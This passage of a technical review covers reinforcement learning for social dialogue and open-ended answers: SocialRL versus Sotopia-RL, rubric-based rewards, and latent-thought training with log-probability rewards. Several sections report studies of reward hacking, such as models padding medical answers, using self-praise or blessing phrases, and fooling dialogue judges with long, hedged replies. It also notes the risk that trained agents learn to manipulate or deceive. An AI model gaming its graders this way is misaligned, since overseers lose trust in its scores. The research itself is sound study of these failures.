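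In tests with GPT-5.5 as the other character, Qwen2.5-7B achieved its goal in 63.3% of conversations after training, compared with 52.5% before. Training it only on the outcome, without rewards for individual turns, gave 53.2%, almost no improvement. Training with fixed, equal weights for all six dimensions gave 58.7%.

Leaving out one dimension at a time shows a trade-off between goals and relationships. Without goal advancement, the success rate fell to 55.3%, and the relationship score, which runs from −1 to 1, fell from 0.52 to 0.49. Without relational attunement, the success rate fell only to 61.8%, but the relationship score fell to 0.40.

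### Why a group average suits conversation badly

Wang and colleagues chose PPO because they think GRPO's group average is the wrong comparison for long conversations. After a few turns, the conversations in a group may have little in common. For example, one buyer may have almost agreed to $90 while another is insulted and walking away.

Suppose the expected reward from this point is 0.9 with the first buyer and 0.1 with the second, so the average is 0.5. With the first buyer, the seller makes a careless remark, and the conversation ends with a reward of 0.7. With the second, the seller apologises well and gets 0.3.

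| Seller's turn | Expected reward | Actual reward | Compared with the group average | Compared with the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless remark | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Good apology | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

With the group average, the careless remark gets positive credit and the apology gets negative credit. A perfect value network would reverse this, because it compares each result with what the seller could expect in that situation.

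Over many conversations, such errors tend to cancel out. A better remark to the first buyer would have earned even more than the careless one, so it would still gain ground. Wang and colleagues prove that with large groups, GRPO pushes the model in the same direction as an ideal version of PPO on average. The drawback is additional noise:

noise of GRPO ≈ noise of PPO + Δ

Here Δ is the sum over all turns of the squared gap between the expected reward in the actual situation and the group's baseline, with each turn weighted by how strongly it affects the update. The formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the example, both gaps are 0.4. Longer conversations have more turns where such gaps can arise.

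The argument holds only if the value network can tell the two buyers apart. According to the paper's derivation, GRPO is the better choice if the value network's errors add more noise than Δ. The argument also doesn't apply to Sotopia-RL, where GRPO compares 16 possible turns in the same situation.

The results are consistent with the theory. With the same rewards and model, PPO reached 63.3%, while GRPO reached 53.4%, which is barely better than no training. However, this is one comparison with one small model, and neither algorithm was consistently better in the RLVER experiments.

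### SocialRL against Sotopia-RL and GPT-5.5

Wang and colleagues tested the models with four partners. One set of test scenarios came from synthetic conversations that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) produced for an earlier training method in *SOTOPIA-π*. Another set, AgentSense, draws on film and television scripts. The table gives averages over the four partners, with the goal result first and the change in the relationship second. The middle three columns all use Qwen2.5-7B.

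| Test | Before training | Sotopia-RL | SocialRL | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π scenarios | 42.3%, 0.31 | 48.6%, 0.26 | 52.3%, 0.36 | 69.0%, 0.39 |
| AgentSense | 58.4%, 0.36 | 64.1%, 0.39 | 66.7%, 0.43 | 91.7%, 0.49 |
| Sotopia, full set | 5.78, 1.99 | 6.53, 2.18 | 6.95, 2.18 | 8.66, 2.45 |
| Sotopia, hard set | 4.55, 1.83 | 5.09, 1.79 | 5.99, 1.81 | 7.99, 2.18 |

On the SOTOPIA-π scenarios, Sotopia-RL improved goal achievement but somewhat worsened relationships, while SocialRL improved both. GPT-5.5, a much stronger commercial model without this training, was still well ahead on every test.

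SocialRL's lead over Sotopia-RL depended on the partner. When an untrained Qwen2.5-7B played the other character, Sotopia-RL did better on both Sotopia sets, scoring 6.92 against 6.34 on the hard one. The SocialRL team also had to reimplement Sotopia-RL and may have tuned it less than their own method.

SocialRL raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four small models and four tests (counting a point on Sotopia's ten-point scale as ten percentage points). But on the hard set with GPT-5.5 as the partner, training lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma-3-4B's from 7.05 to 6.22.

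### The judge in both the reward and the test

In Sotopia-RL, GPT-4o wrote the conversations the model first imitated, provided the rewards, and judged the test conversations. It also played the other character in the main comparison. As with RLVER, part of any gain may therefore come from learning what the judge scores highly.

The problem had already appeared in *SOTOPIA-π*, which trained a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. On the hard set, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 for goals and itself 5.89, while human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 overrated the model trained on its ratings by more than twice as much as it overrated itself, and the gap grew as training went on.

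Yu and colleagues report a similar comparison for Sotopia-RL. Two people rated each of 28 conversations per method without knowing which method produced it.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Sotopia-RL, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Sotopia-RL, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

People also preferred Sotopia-RL to the earlier method, so part of the improvement is probably real. But the gain was about half as large in their scores as in GPT-4o's. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the score given by GPT-4o by 0.60 and the score given by people by only 0.09. With 28 conversations, that 0.09 increase could easily be chance.

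Yu and colleagues conclude that there was no reward hacking, because the gains also appeared with four other language models as judges and with several partners. The results with other judges show that the model didn't merely exploit a quirk of GPT-4o, but it could still have exploited preferences that language models share. Training increased the average length of its turns from 37 words to 77, and its conversations from about 14 turns to nearly 20. The researchers interpret this as richer conversation, but it could also have impressed judges that favour length. The gains varied widely by partner. On the hard set, Sotopia-RL scored 1.48 points higher than the imitation model when GPT-4o played the other character, but only 0.17 higher when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

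The reward did not include keeping secrets, and the model became worse at it. On the full set, its score for secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61, and in one variant with unequal weights it fell to −1.31. The average over all seven dimensions still rose, so the headline figures don't show this decline.

SocialRL separates the roles somewhat better. One language model scores the individual turns, and another, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judges the results. Three people rated 100 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. Even correlations this high don't rule out overrating. In the Sotopia-RL comparison, the correlation was highest for the model that GPT-4o overrated the most.

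SocialRL's judge also defines success narrowly. It must find a quotation in which the other character clearly agrees, and a firm yes counts even if the agreed plan can't work. In one example, Ethan's goal is to get Benjamin to play faster in a board game without offending him. The untrained model, playing Ethan, was so relaxed about the delay that Benjamin set himself a one-minute limit, and the judge gave Ethan 0. The trained model proposed a timer, Benjamin suggested ninety seconds, and Ethan got 1. The relationship score was the same both times. The judge correctly credited only the trained model with doing something about the problem, but the other players might have been equally happy with either result.

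For SAVOIR, five experts rated how strategic responses were in the 14 hard scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 5. SAVOIR averaged 4.06 and Sotopia-RL 3.41. The experts also thought SAVOIR divided the credit more fairly in 67% of comparisons, and Sotopia-RL in 16%. These ratings support the method's central idea. However, the instructions reserved the top rating for tactics such as anchoring and framing, which honest and dishonest sellers can both use.

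All these human raters were reading conversations between language models. A real buyer could wait until noon to see whether anyone else came for the chair. Yu and colleagues leave testing with people to future work, and they note the risk that agents trained this way could learn to manipulate or deceive.

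## Rubric rewards: taking the method beyond mathematics and code

Researchers have studied rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, like those in SocialRL, most closely in medicine and science, where an answer may be several paragraphs long but experts agree on much of what it should contain. Most of the evidence on how rubric rewards fail therefore comes from these fields, and applying it to social replies requires further argument.

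### A checklist as a reward

At the data company Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The model writing a rubric saw a reference answer to the question and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then gave the policy's answer a mark of 1 for each criterion it met and 0 for each one it missed. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

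reward = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. An answer earns a pitfall's points by avoiding it. If the rubric has only one criterion, such as "the final answer is 77", the formula gives 1 or 0, so RLVR is a special case of it.

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table scores two invented answers against the rubric for this question. The long one works through the formula, quotes the patient's blood values, and warns about overcorrection, but still recommends all 780. The short one recommends 150 and explains in a sentence why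 more would be dangerous.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, 780 units | Short answer, 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the acidity as severe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
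| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.55** | **0.49** |

The long answer gets the higher reward even though it gives about five times the recommended dose, because the points for background information make up for the wrong decision. A judge that gave credit for the calculation without noticing that the adjusted dose was missing would widen the gap, raising the long answer's reward to 0.68.

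Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the training judge had no rubric and 31.7% when it had only a reference answer. Training with the physicians' rubrics worked no better than training with rubrics that a language model wrote with access to a reference answer.

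In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the HealthBench answers, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. But rubric training also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond by up to 7% relative to training without a rubric, and those gains can't have come from fitting the judge, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test that doesn't need one.

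Leaving the pitfalls out of the rubrics did not change the result. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate a model's mistakes.

### Reasoning before a reply, and fragments of good answers

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models That Think, Chat Better*, kept an ordinary reward model trained on people's preferences but had the policy write a long chain of thought before each reply. In their method, RLMT (reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking), the reward model scores only the reply. The training prompts were about 7,500 requests that people had made to chatbots.

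Each model trained to think first had a counterpart trained to reply directly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks with thinking and 35.8 without. Models trained to reason only on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower than the RLMT models on chat and creative writing, so reasoning skills from checkable problems do not automatically carry over. However, thinking first does not make the reward more reliable, and language models also judged the chat benchmarks.

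*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from training. Before training, a language model picks out the key points of a reference answer and a few keywords for each. During training, a program looks for those keywords in the policy's answer. The score for a key point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, divided by the number of keywords found in whichever text has more. If a reference condolence message contains "dinner" and "Thursday" and the model's message contains only "dinner", the score is 0.5. Other small programs score style features such as length and formatting, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

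A small Qwen model trained with this method, RLVRR, averaged 31.1 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 28.8 when trained with a reward model, 28.3 with a judge using rubrics, and 27.5 with a reward based on the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer. But the program measures resemblance to a few good answers. A reply offering to walk the colleague's dog on Saturday would get no credit for that key point unless a reference answer had used the same words. This is a milder form of the problem BLEU had with the invitation to see a movie, and using three references instead of one reduces it. Jiang and colleagues have no separate check for tone and expect the keywords to capture it implicitly.

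### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Three researchers who worked on *Rubrics as Rewards* later helped investigate how such training goes wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones. They did each training run twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

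A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% of each. In a separate check, the panel's members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders usually agree with one another, though the panel can still be wrong.

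Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated how many of these new credits were undeserved:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the judge newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure is conservative.

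| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credits were for things that no panel member could find in the answer. The larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed the same rise.

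The rate could also rise for a more innocent reason. Once a model runs out of real improvements, the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the new credits. HealthBench gives more direct evidence of harm. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316. The weak judge was therefore useful for the first 200 steps and mildly harmful after that. (The paper puts the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but its own scores imply 19%.)

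Few developers could afford to run three frontier models at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrank while the panel's marks were improving, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest marks. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training.

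In the same test, the untrained medical model earned 0.75 from the panel when it could read the rubric. Without the rubric, the model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The untrained model could already do most of what the rubrics required, so much of what training had to teach was how to guess their contents.

### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion but the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the error in each, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

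- **Part of a criterion (36% of cases).** The judge accepts an answer that meets only some of a criterion's conditions, such as one that shows the calculation but not the adjusted dose.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge credits something the answer never states. For example, an answer recommends 150 units and the judge assumes that it also explained why.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepts something related but different, such as a general remark about side effects in place of a warning about overcorrection.

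The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same.

### Higher marks for worse answers

The study's second finding is about answers that a judge grades accurately. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained by the strong judge on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it rated the answers without them. The panel also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7.

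| Quality, rated without a rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers covered more but were worse in every other respect. They grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

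The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%.

It's fairly easy to list the facts that belong in an answer about acidic blood, but nobody can list every way the answer could be false, padded or beside the point. If the rubric has no criterion for padding, even a judge that never makes a mistake will give a long, padded answer points for each fact it includes and deduct nothing for the padding.

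This evidence has weaknesses. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Those instructions would count against the trained model's style, and no people compared the full answers. The researchers also didn't retrain the model with more "avoid" criteria, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Still, factual correctness is not a matter of taste, and all three panel models rated the trained model lower on it.

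### How the marks add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine and traced part of it to the weighted sum. The study measured coverage, the share of case-specific criteria an answer met, and appropriateness, which used physicians' criteria that were not used in training. One of these criteria was whether an answer made an emergency referral clear instead of burying it. Ordinary rubric training raised a small Qwen model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case.

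The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only the scoring. They grouped related criteria and awarded a group's points only if the answer met all of them. In the bicarbonate example, the long answer would earn nothing for the formula if it were grouped with the recommended dose. This scoring raised appropriateness to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a failure clause, which names a mistake that cancels the group's points. ProRubric reached 36.8 without losing coverage. Shortening the answers by 42% under the original scoring raised appropriateness only slightly, to 27.1.

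So how the marks are added up matters, but even the best version ended 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Part of ProRubric's small advantage over simple grouping came from the failure clauses, which are new criteria that a language model had to write. These results therefore support both explanations, since points for easy criteria could offset serious failures and some serious failures had no criterion.

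### What other remedies achieved

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scored all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable. Suppose a model has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary because the rubrics often include "well organised". With dropout, the summary earns reward only on the steps where that criterion remains.

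The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results. Late in training, Claude scored models trained with dropout up to 3 points higher on difficult HealthBench questions and up to 7 points higher on a science benchmark. Dropout barely changed the models' best scores and mostly slowed the later decline. The largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. By then, answers from the model trained without dropout consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

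An existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most did worse than no remedy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check every criterion that a program could check. For a question about an image, a language model extracts the value given in the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. A judge marks only the criteria that need interpretation. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, so the long bicarbonate answer would get 0.

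The researchers tested the scoring on deliberately bad answers. Without the program, the rate of undeserved credit rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for answers that never reached a conclusion, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for answers designed to fool the judge. These differences are modest, and the tasks involved images and mostly had definite answers. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the scoring model. In a condolence, it could check little beyond the length and the spelling of the father's name.

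*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CHERRL, a testbed that makes reward hacking easier to study by adding a known flaw to the reward. An ordinary judge scores each answer, and a second judge adds a bonus whenever it detects a chosen feature, such as certain words, self-praise or phrases of blessing. Because the researchers know what earns the bonus, they can tell when the model starts to exploit it.

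On medical questions, the model began exploiting blessing phrases at about step 68 and self-praise only at about step 460. Early in training, blessing phrases were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, while self-praise was more common in poor ones. The researchers think training reinforces a trick sooner if it tends to appear in answers that are good for other reasons. The self-praising model ended with a HealthBench score of 36.1, compared with 47.4 after the same training without a bonus and 42.8 before training. An AI agent that read only the training logs could estimate when the exploitation began, with an average error of about 20 steps, but it doesn't correct the reward.

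### A condolence that meets every criterion

Suppose a developer writes a rubric for messages to the colleague whose father has died. The short message reads, "I'm so sorry about your dad. I've taken your Monday shift, so please don't think about work." The long one, at 400 words, expresses deepest sympathy on the loss of a beloved father, says that everyone grieves differently and that all feelings are valid, recommends rest, friends and a counsellor, and ends by asking the colleague to get in touch if there is anything the sender can do.

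| Criterion | Weight | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the loss | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Offers help | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises the colleague's feelings | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the father | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests sources of support | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids hurtful remarks | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.78** | **1.00** |

Many people would prefer the short message, but the long one meets every criterion in the rubric, so the judge scored it correctly and a stronger judge would give it the same score. Requiring answers to meet whole groups of criteria, dropping half the criteria at random, or making the essential ones mandatory wouldn't lower the long message's reward.

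The developer could add a word limit, which a program can check. The more serious fault is that the sender could have sent the same message to anyone who had lost a father. A criterion such as "shows real understanding of this person" would address that, but even the experts in the empathy study agreed poorly on such questions. A developer who keeps only criteria that judges can mark reliably will tend to keep those that a formulaic message can satisfy. The CHERRL results also suggest that a model would probably soon discover a judge's bias toward kind stock phrases, because good condolences often contain them too.

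Some evidence goes against this prediction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on rubrics for general dialogue and for writing, then had two language models compare the results without a rubric. Both preferred the trained model. In dialogue, the untrained model won only 24% of comparisons with one judge and 45% with the other, and in writing it won almost none. Rubric training may therefore do less damage in conversation than in medicine, or even improve it. But in dialogue the trained model also scored 7 points lower on a separate measure of appropriateness. No people took part in the comparison, and language models may well rate a 400-word condolence higher than the colleague would.

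## Predicting the next line of dialogue: rewarding thoughts nobody can observe

A transcript records what people said but not what they were thinking. If a mother tells her sick child that she will stay at home today, the text omits the worry and planning behind her remark. This makes it difficult to teach a language model to think before it speaks, because transcripts contain no thoughts for it to copy, and nobody can grade the thoughts it writes without real ones to compare them with.

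In mathematics, RLVR avoids this problem by scoring only the final answer. A transcript allows something similar because it contains what the person said next. Researchers can give a model a conversation up to some point, let it think, and reward it for predicting the next line. The thought is then a latent variable, which influences the data but never appears in it.

### Two rewards, with and without thinking

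In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) of Stanford University compared two ways of rewarding such predictions. They used DailyDialog, a collection of conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk. Its 11,118 training conversations average seven or eight turns. They cut each conversation after every turn, which gave them 76,052 examples of a conversation and the line that came next. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these examples in four ways, combining each reward with either thinking first or replying directly.

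One reward came from a judge, another copy of the same small model. The policy wrote 16 replies to each conversation. The judge compared each one with the real reply and gave it up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one more for including all the same information.

The other reward was the log-probability of the real reply. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including text it didn't write, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 1, and more negative values mean lower probabilities. For a model that replies directly, raising this number is ordinary supervised training on the transcripts.

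Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and picked the more appropriate reply in each pair. A model that did as well as the real speakers would win 50% of the time.

| Training | Thinks first | Mean log-probability of real reply | As a probability | Wins against real reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.5% |
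| Judge | No | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Judge | Yes | −10.2 | 0.004% | 0% |
| Log-probability | No | −1.72 | 18% | 47.25% |
| Log-probability | Yes | −1.24 | 29% | 49.75% |

The log-probabilities appear to be averages per token, since no model could give an entire reply a 29% chance of being the next line.

Both judge-trained models lost every comparison, while both models trained on log-probability came close to matching the real speakers. The evidence that thinking helped comes from the log-probabilities. The human ratings don't show it, because the gap between the last two rows is 2.5 percentage points, or five judgements out of 200, which could easily be luck.

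### How the models fooled the judge

The models learned to fool the judge even though it could see the real reply, which should have made this harder. They wrote very long replies, repeated what the other speaker had just said, confirmed details nobody had questioned, asked needless questions, and put alternative replies in brackets. Some of these tricks suit the reward well, because a reply that covers every possibility will probably include whatever information the real one contained. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned others.

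Models that wrote out thoughts before replying exploited the judge more successfully. Their reward reached about 1.8 out of 2, compared with 1.4 for models that replied directly, and the log-probability they gave the real reply fell much further. The researchers conclude that thinking amplifies whatever the reward encourages. The higher scores of RLVER's models with written thoughts are therefore ambiguous, since thinking can help a model exploit a scorer as well as understand a person.

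The fall in log-probability doesn't by itself prove that the models got worse. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on a set of mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Its accuracy rose from 14% to 38%, while the log-probability of the reference answers fell from −2.57 to −3.55. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more confident in its most likely answer, and log-probability heavily penalises confident mistakes. A model that always gave one excellent reply would also score badly if the real speakers had said something else. The measure therefore favours models trained to raise it, and the annotators' verdict is better evidence that the judge-trained models failed.

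The choice of criteria may have contributed to the failure. The researchers had also considered rewarding replies that matched the real speaker's intention and style. But when they compared judges with human ratings of 50 examples, even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, had a correlation of only 0.34 with people on intention and 0.35 on style. Its correlations on meaning and completeness were above 0.5, so they used those two criteria. The reward therefore left out much of what makes a reply sound like a person, and it did little to penalize long-winded replies.

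Claude was too expensive to use in training, so Gandhi and colleagues chose the small Qwen judge, because its scores also correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. But two correlations of 0.5 in a chain don't ensure that the first scorer agrees with the last at all. The tricks that worked on Qwen worked less well on Claude, so a stronger training judge might have produced a different result.

A later experiment suggests that it can. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write what a particular person would say next, given some of that person's earlier messages. Their judge was more than a hundred times the size of Gandhi and colleagues'. It was given the real reply and the model's reply, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 which one the person had written. The reward stopped rising at a rating of 5. In early trials, models had learned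 to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones, which the researchers took as a sign of reward hacking.

They then asked 360 people to pick out the real reply. Participants chose the model's reply 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit discussions. When the model was instead rewarded for similarity to the real reply, a reward much like the one that failed at Stanford, the figures were 50% and 52%. With supervised training alone, they were 49% and 41%. So training with a judge need not ruin a model's conversation. Besides using a larger judge, this team penalised replies of the wrong length and started from a model that already imitated people. No experiment has tested the effects of these differences separately.

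A perfect imitation would fool people half the time, so a model that fools them 57% of the time may have learned to write what people think a real user sounds like, rather than what real users write.

### Matching how often people say things

A model has fewer ways to exploit a log-probability reward, because the text it has to predict is fixed. It can raise the reward only by giving more probability to what the person said, not by adding compliments or extra detail. Any probability it gives to one reply has to come from others.

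The two rewards also teach a model to handle disagreement differently. Suppose that 60% of people who write to a bereaved colleague offer to bring dinner, and 40% don't. A model gets the best average log-probability, −0.67, by giving the offer a probability of 60%. A model that is 99% sure of the offer scores −1.85, because it gives only a 1% probability to what the other 40% of people do. If the reward instead comes from a judge that slightly prefers messages with the offer, the model does best by offering dinner every time.

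Wang and colleagues object that a person could reasonably say many different things, so training shouldn't treat one recorded reply as the only correct one. This is a strong objection to scoring replies by their similarity to the recorded one, because a good reply with different content gets few points. It is a weaker objection to log-probability, because although each example contains only one reply, across thousands of similar conversations the model scores highest by spreading its probability over the replies people give.

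### How to reward a thought

Supervised training can raise the log-probability of a reply, but it can't teach the model what to think before replying, because the transcript contains no thoughts. Gandhi and colleagues let the model write its own thoughts, and they reward the ones that make the real reply more likely.

Call the conversation so far *x*, the thought *z* and the real reply *y*. The model might have many different thoughts, so its overall probability of giving the real reply is an average over all of them, with likelier thoughts counting for more:

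*p*(*y* | *x*) = average over *z* of *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Suppose a woman says her cat ran away and she still hopes it will come back. The real reply is "I hope so too." Before predicting it, the model may have either of two thoughts, each with probability 0.5. If it thinks she wants encouragement, it gives the real reply a probability of 0.2. If it thinks she wants help with the search, that probability is 0.02. Averaged over the two thoughts, the probability of the real reply is 0.11, and its natural logarithm is −2.21.

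With two thoughts this is easy to calculate, but a real model could write more thoughts than anyone could list. Training can sample only a few, and the logarithm of an average over a few samples is too low on average. Gandhi and colleagues therefore train on a related quantity that they can estimate fairly from samples. Jensen's inequality, a standard result in mathematics, applies to the logarithm because its curve bends downwards. It guarantees that the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

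log *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ average over *z* of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

In the example, the logarithms of 0.2 and 0.02 are −1.61 and −3.91. Their average, −2.76, is a lower bound on the model's true log-probability of −2.21. The true value can never be below the bound, so if training raises the bound far enough, the true value must rise too.

To raise the bound, training adjusts the model's parameters in a direction that is the sum of two terms:

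average over *z* of ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) + average over *z* of (log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*)

∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would most quickly increase whatever follows it. The first term is supervised training, which makes the real reply more likely after a thought the model has written. The second term is reinforcement learning, which changes how likely the thoughts themselves are. The baseline *b* is the average score of the thoughts sampled for the same conversation, as in GRPO. In the example it would be −2.76, so the thought about encouragement gets +1.15 and the thought about searching gets −1.15. The model then becomes more likely to think that the woman wants encouragement.

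Neither term needs a judge, and every thought gets a graded score, even if the model would almost never have written the real reply by itself. The method also doesn't need a simulated user, because the conversation doesn't have to continue.

Training on the bound can favour vague thoughts over specific ones that give better predictions on average. Suppose the model could replace its two specific thoughts with a vague one, such as "she misses her cat", after which the real reply always has a probability of 0.07. That is worse than the specific thoughts' average of 0.11, but its logarithm, −2.66, is better than their average logarithm of −2.76. *RLP* (2025), which applies the same inequality to thoughts during a model's initial training, includes a proof that the bound is exact only when the prediction doesn't depend on which thought the model had. The bound therefore gives some advantage to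 thoughts that don't affect the prediction.

### Probability or its logarithm

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, had already used this bound for questions with reference answers, in a method called JEPO. They also tighten the bound by sampling several thoughts, averaging the probability of the reference answer given each one, and taking the logarithm of that average, rather than scoring each thought separately. In the example of the cat, sampling two thoughts at a time raises the bound from −2.76 to −2.48, and sampling four raises it to −2.32. With enough samples, it approaches the true value of −2.21.

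*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which rewards the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The thought about encouragement would earn 0.2 and the thought about searching 0.02. If only one exact answer counts as correct, each number is the average reward that RLVR would give after that thought. Calculating the average directly is less noisy than sampling an answer and marking it right or wrong.

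The methods also differ in how they train the answer. JEPO's basic version makes the reference answer more likely after every thought, however bad. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that concludes there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Training it to write "6" after that reasoning could teach it to ignore its own thoughts. VeriFree weights this part of the training by the reference answer's probability after the thought, so a thought that leads to the wrong answer has little influence.

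VeriFree works well for short answers. Zhou and colleagues used training questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A model trained with a separate model checking the answers scored 65.9%.

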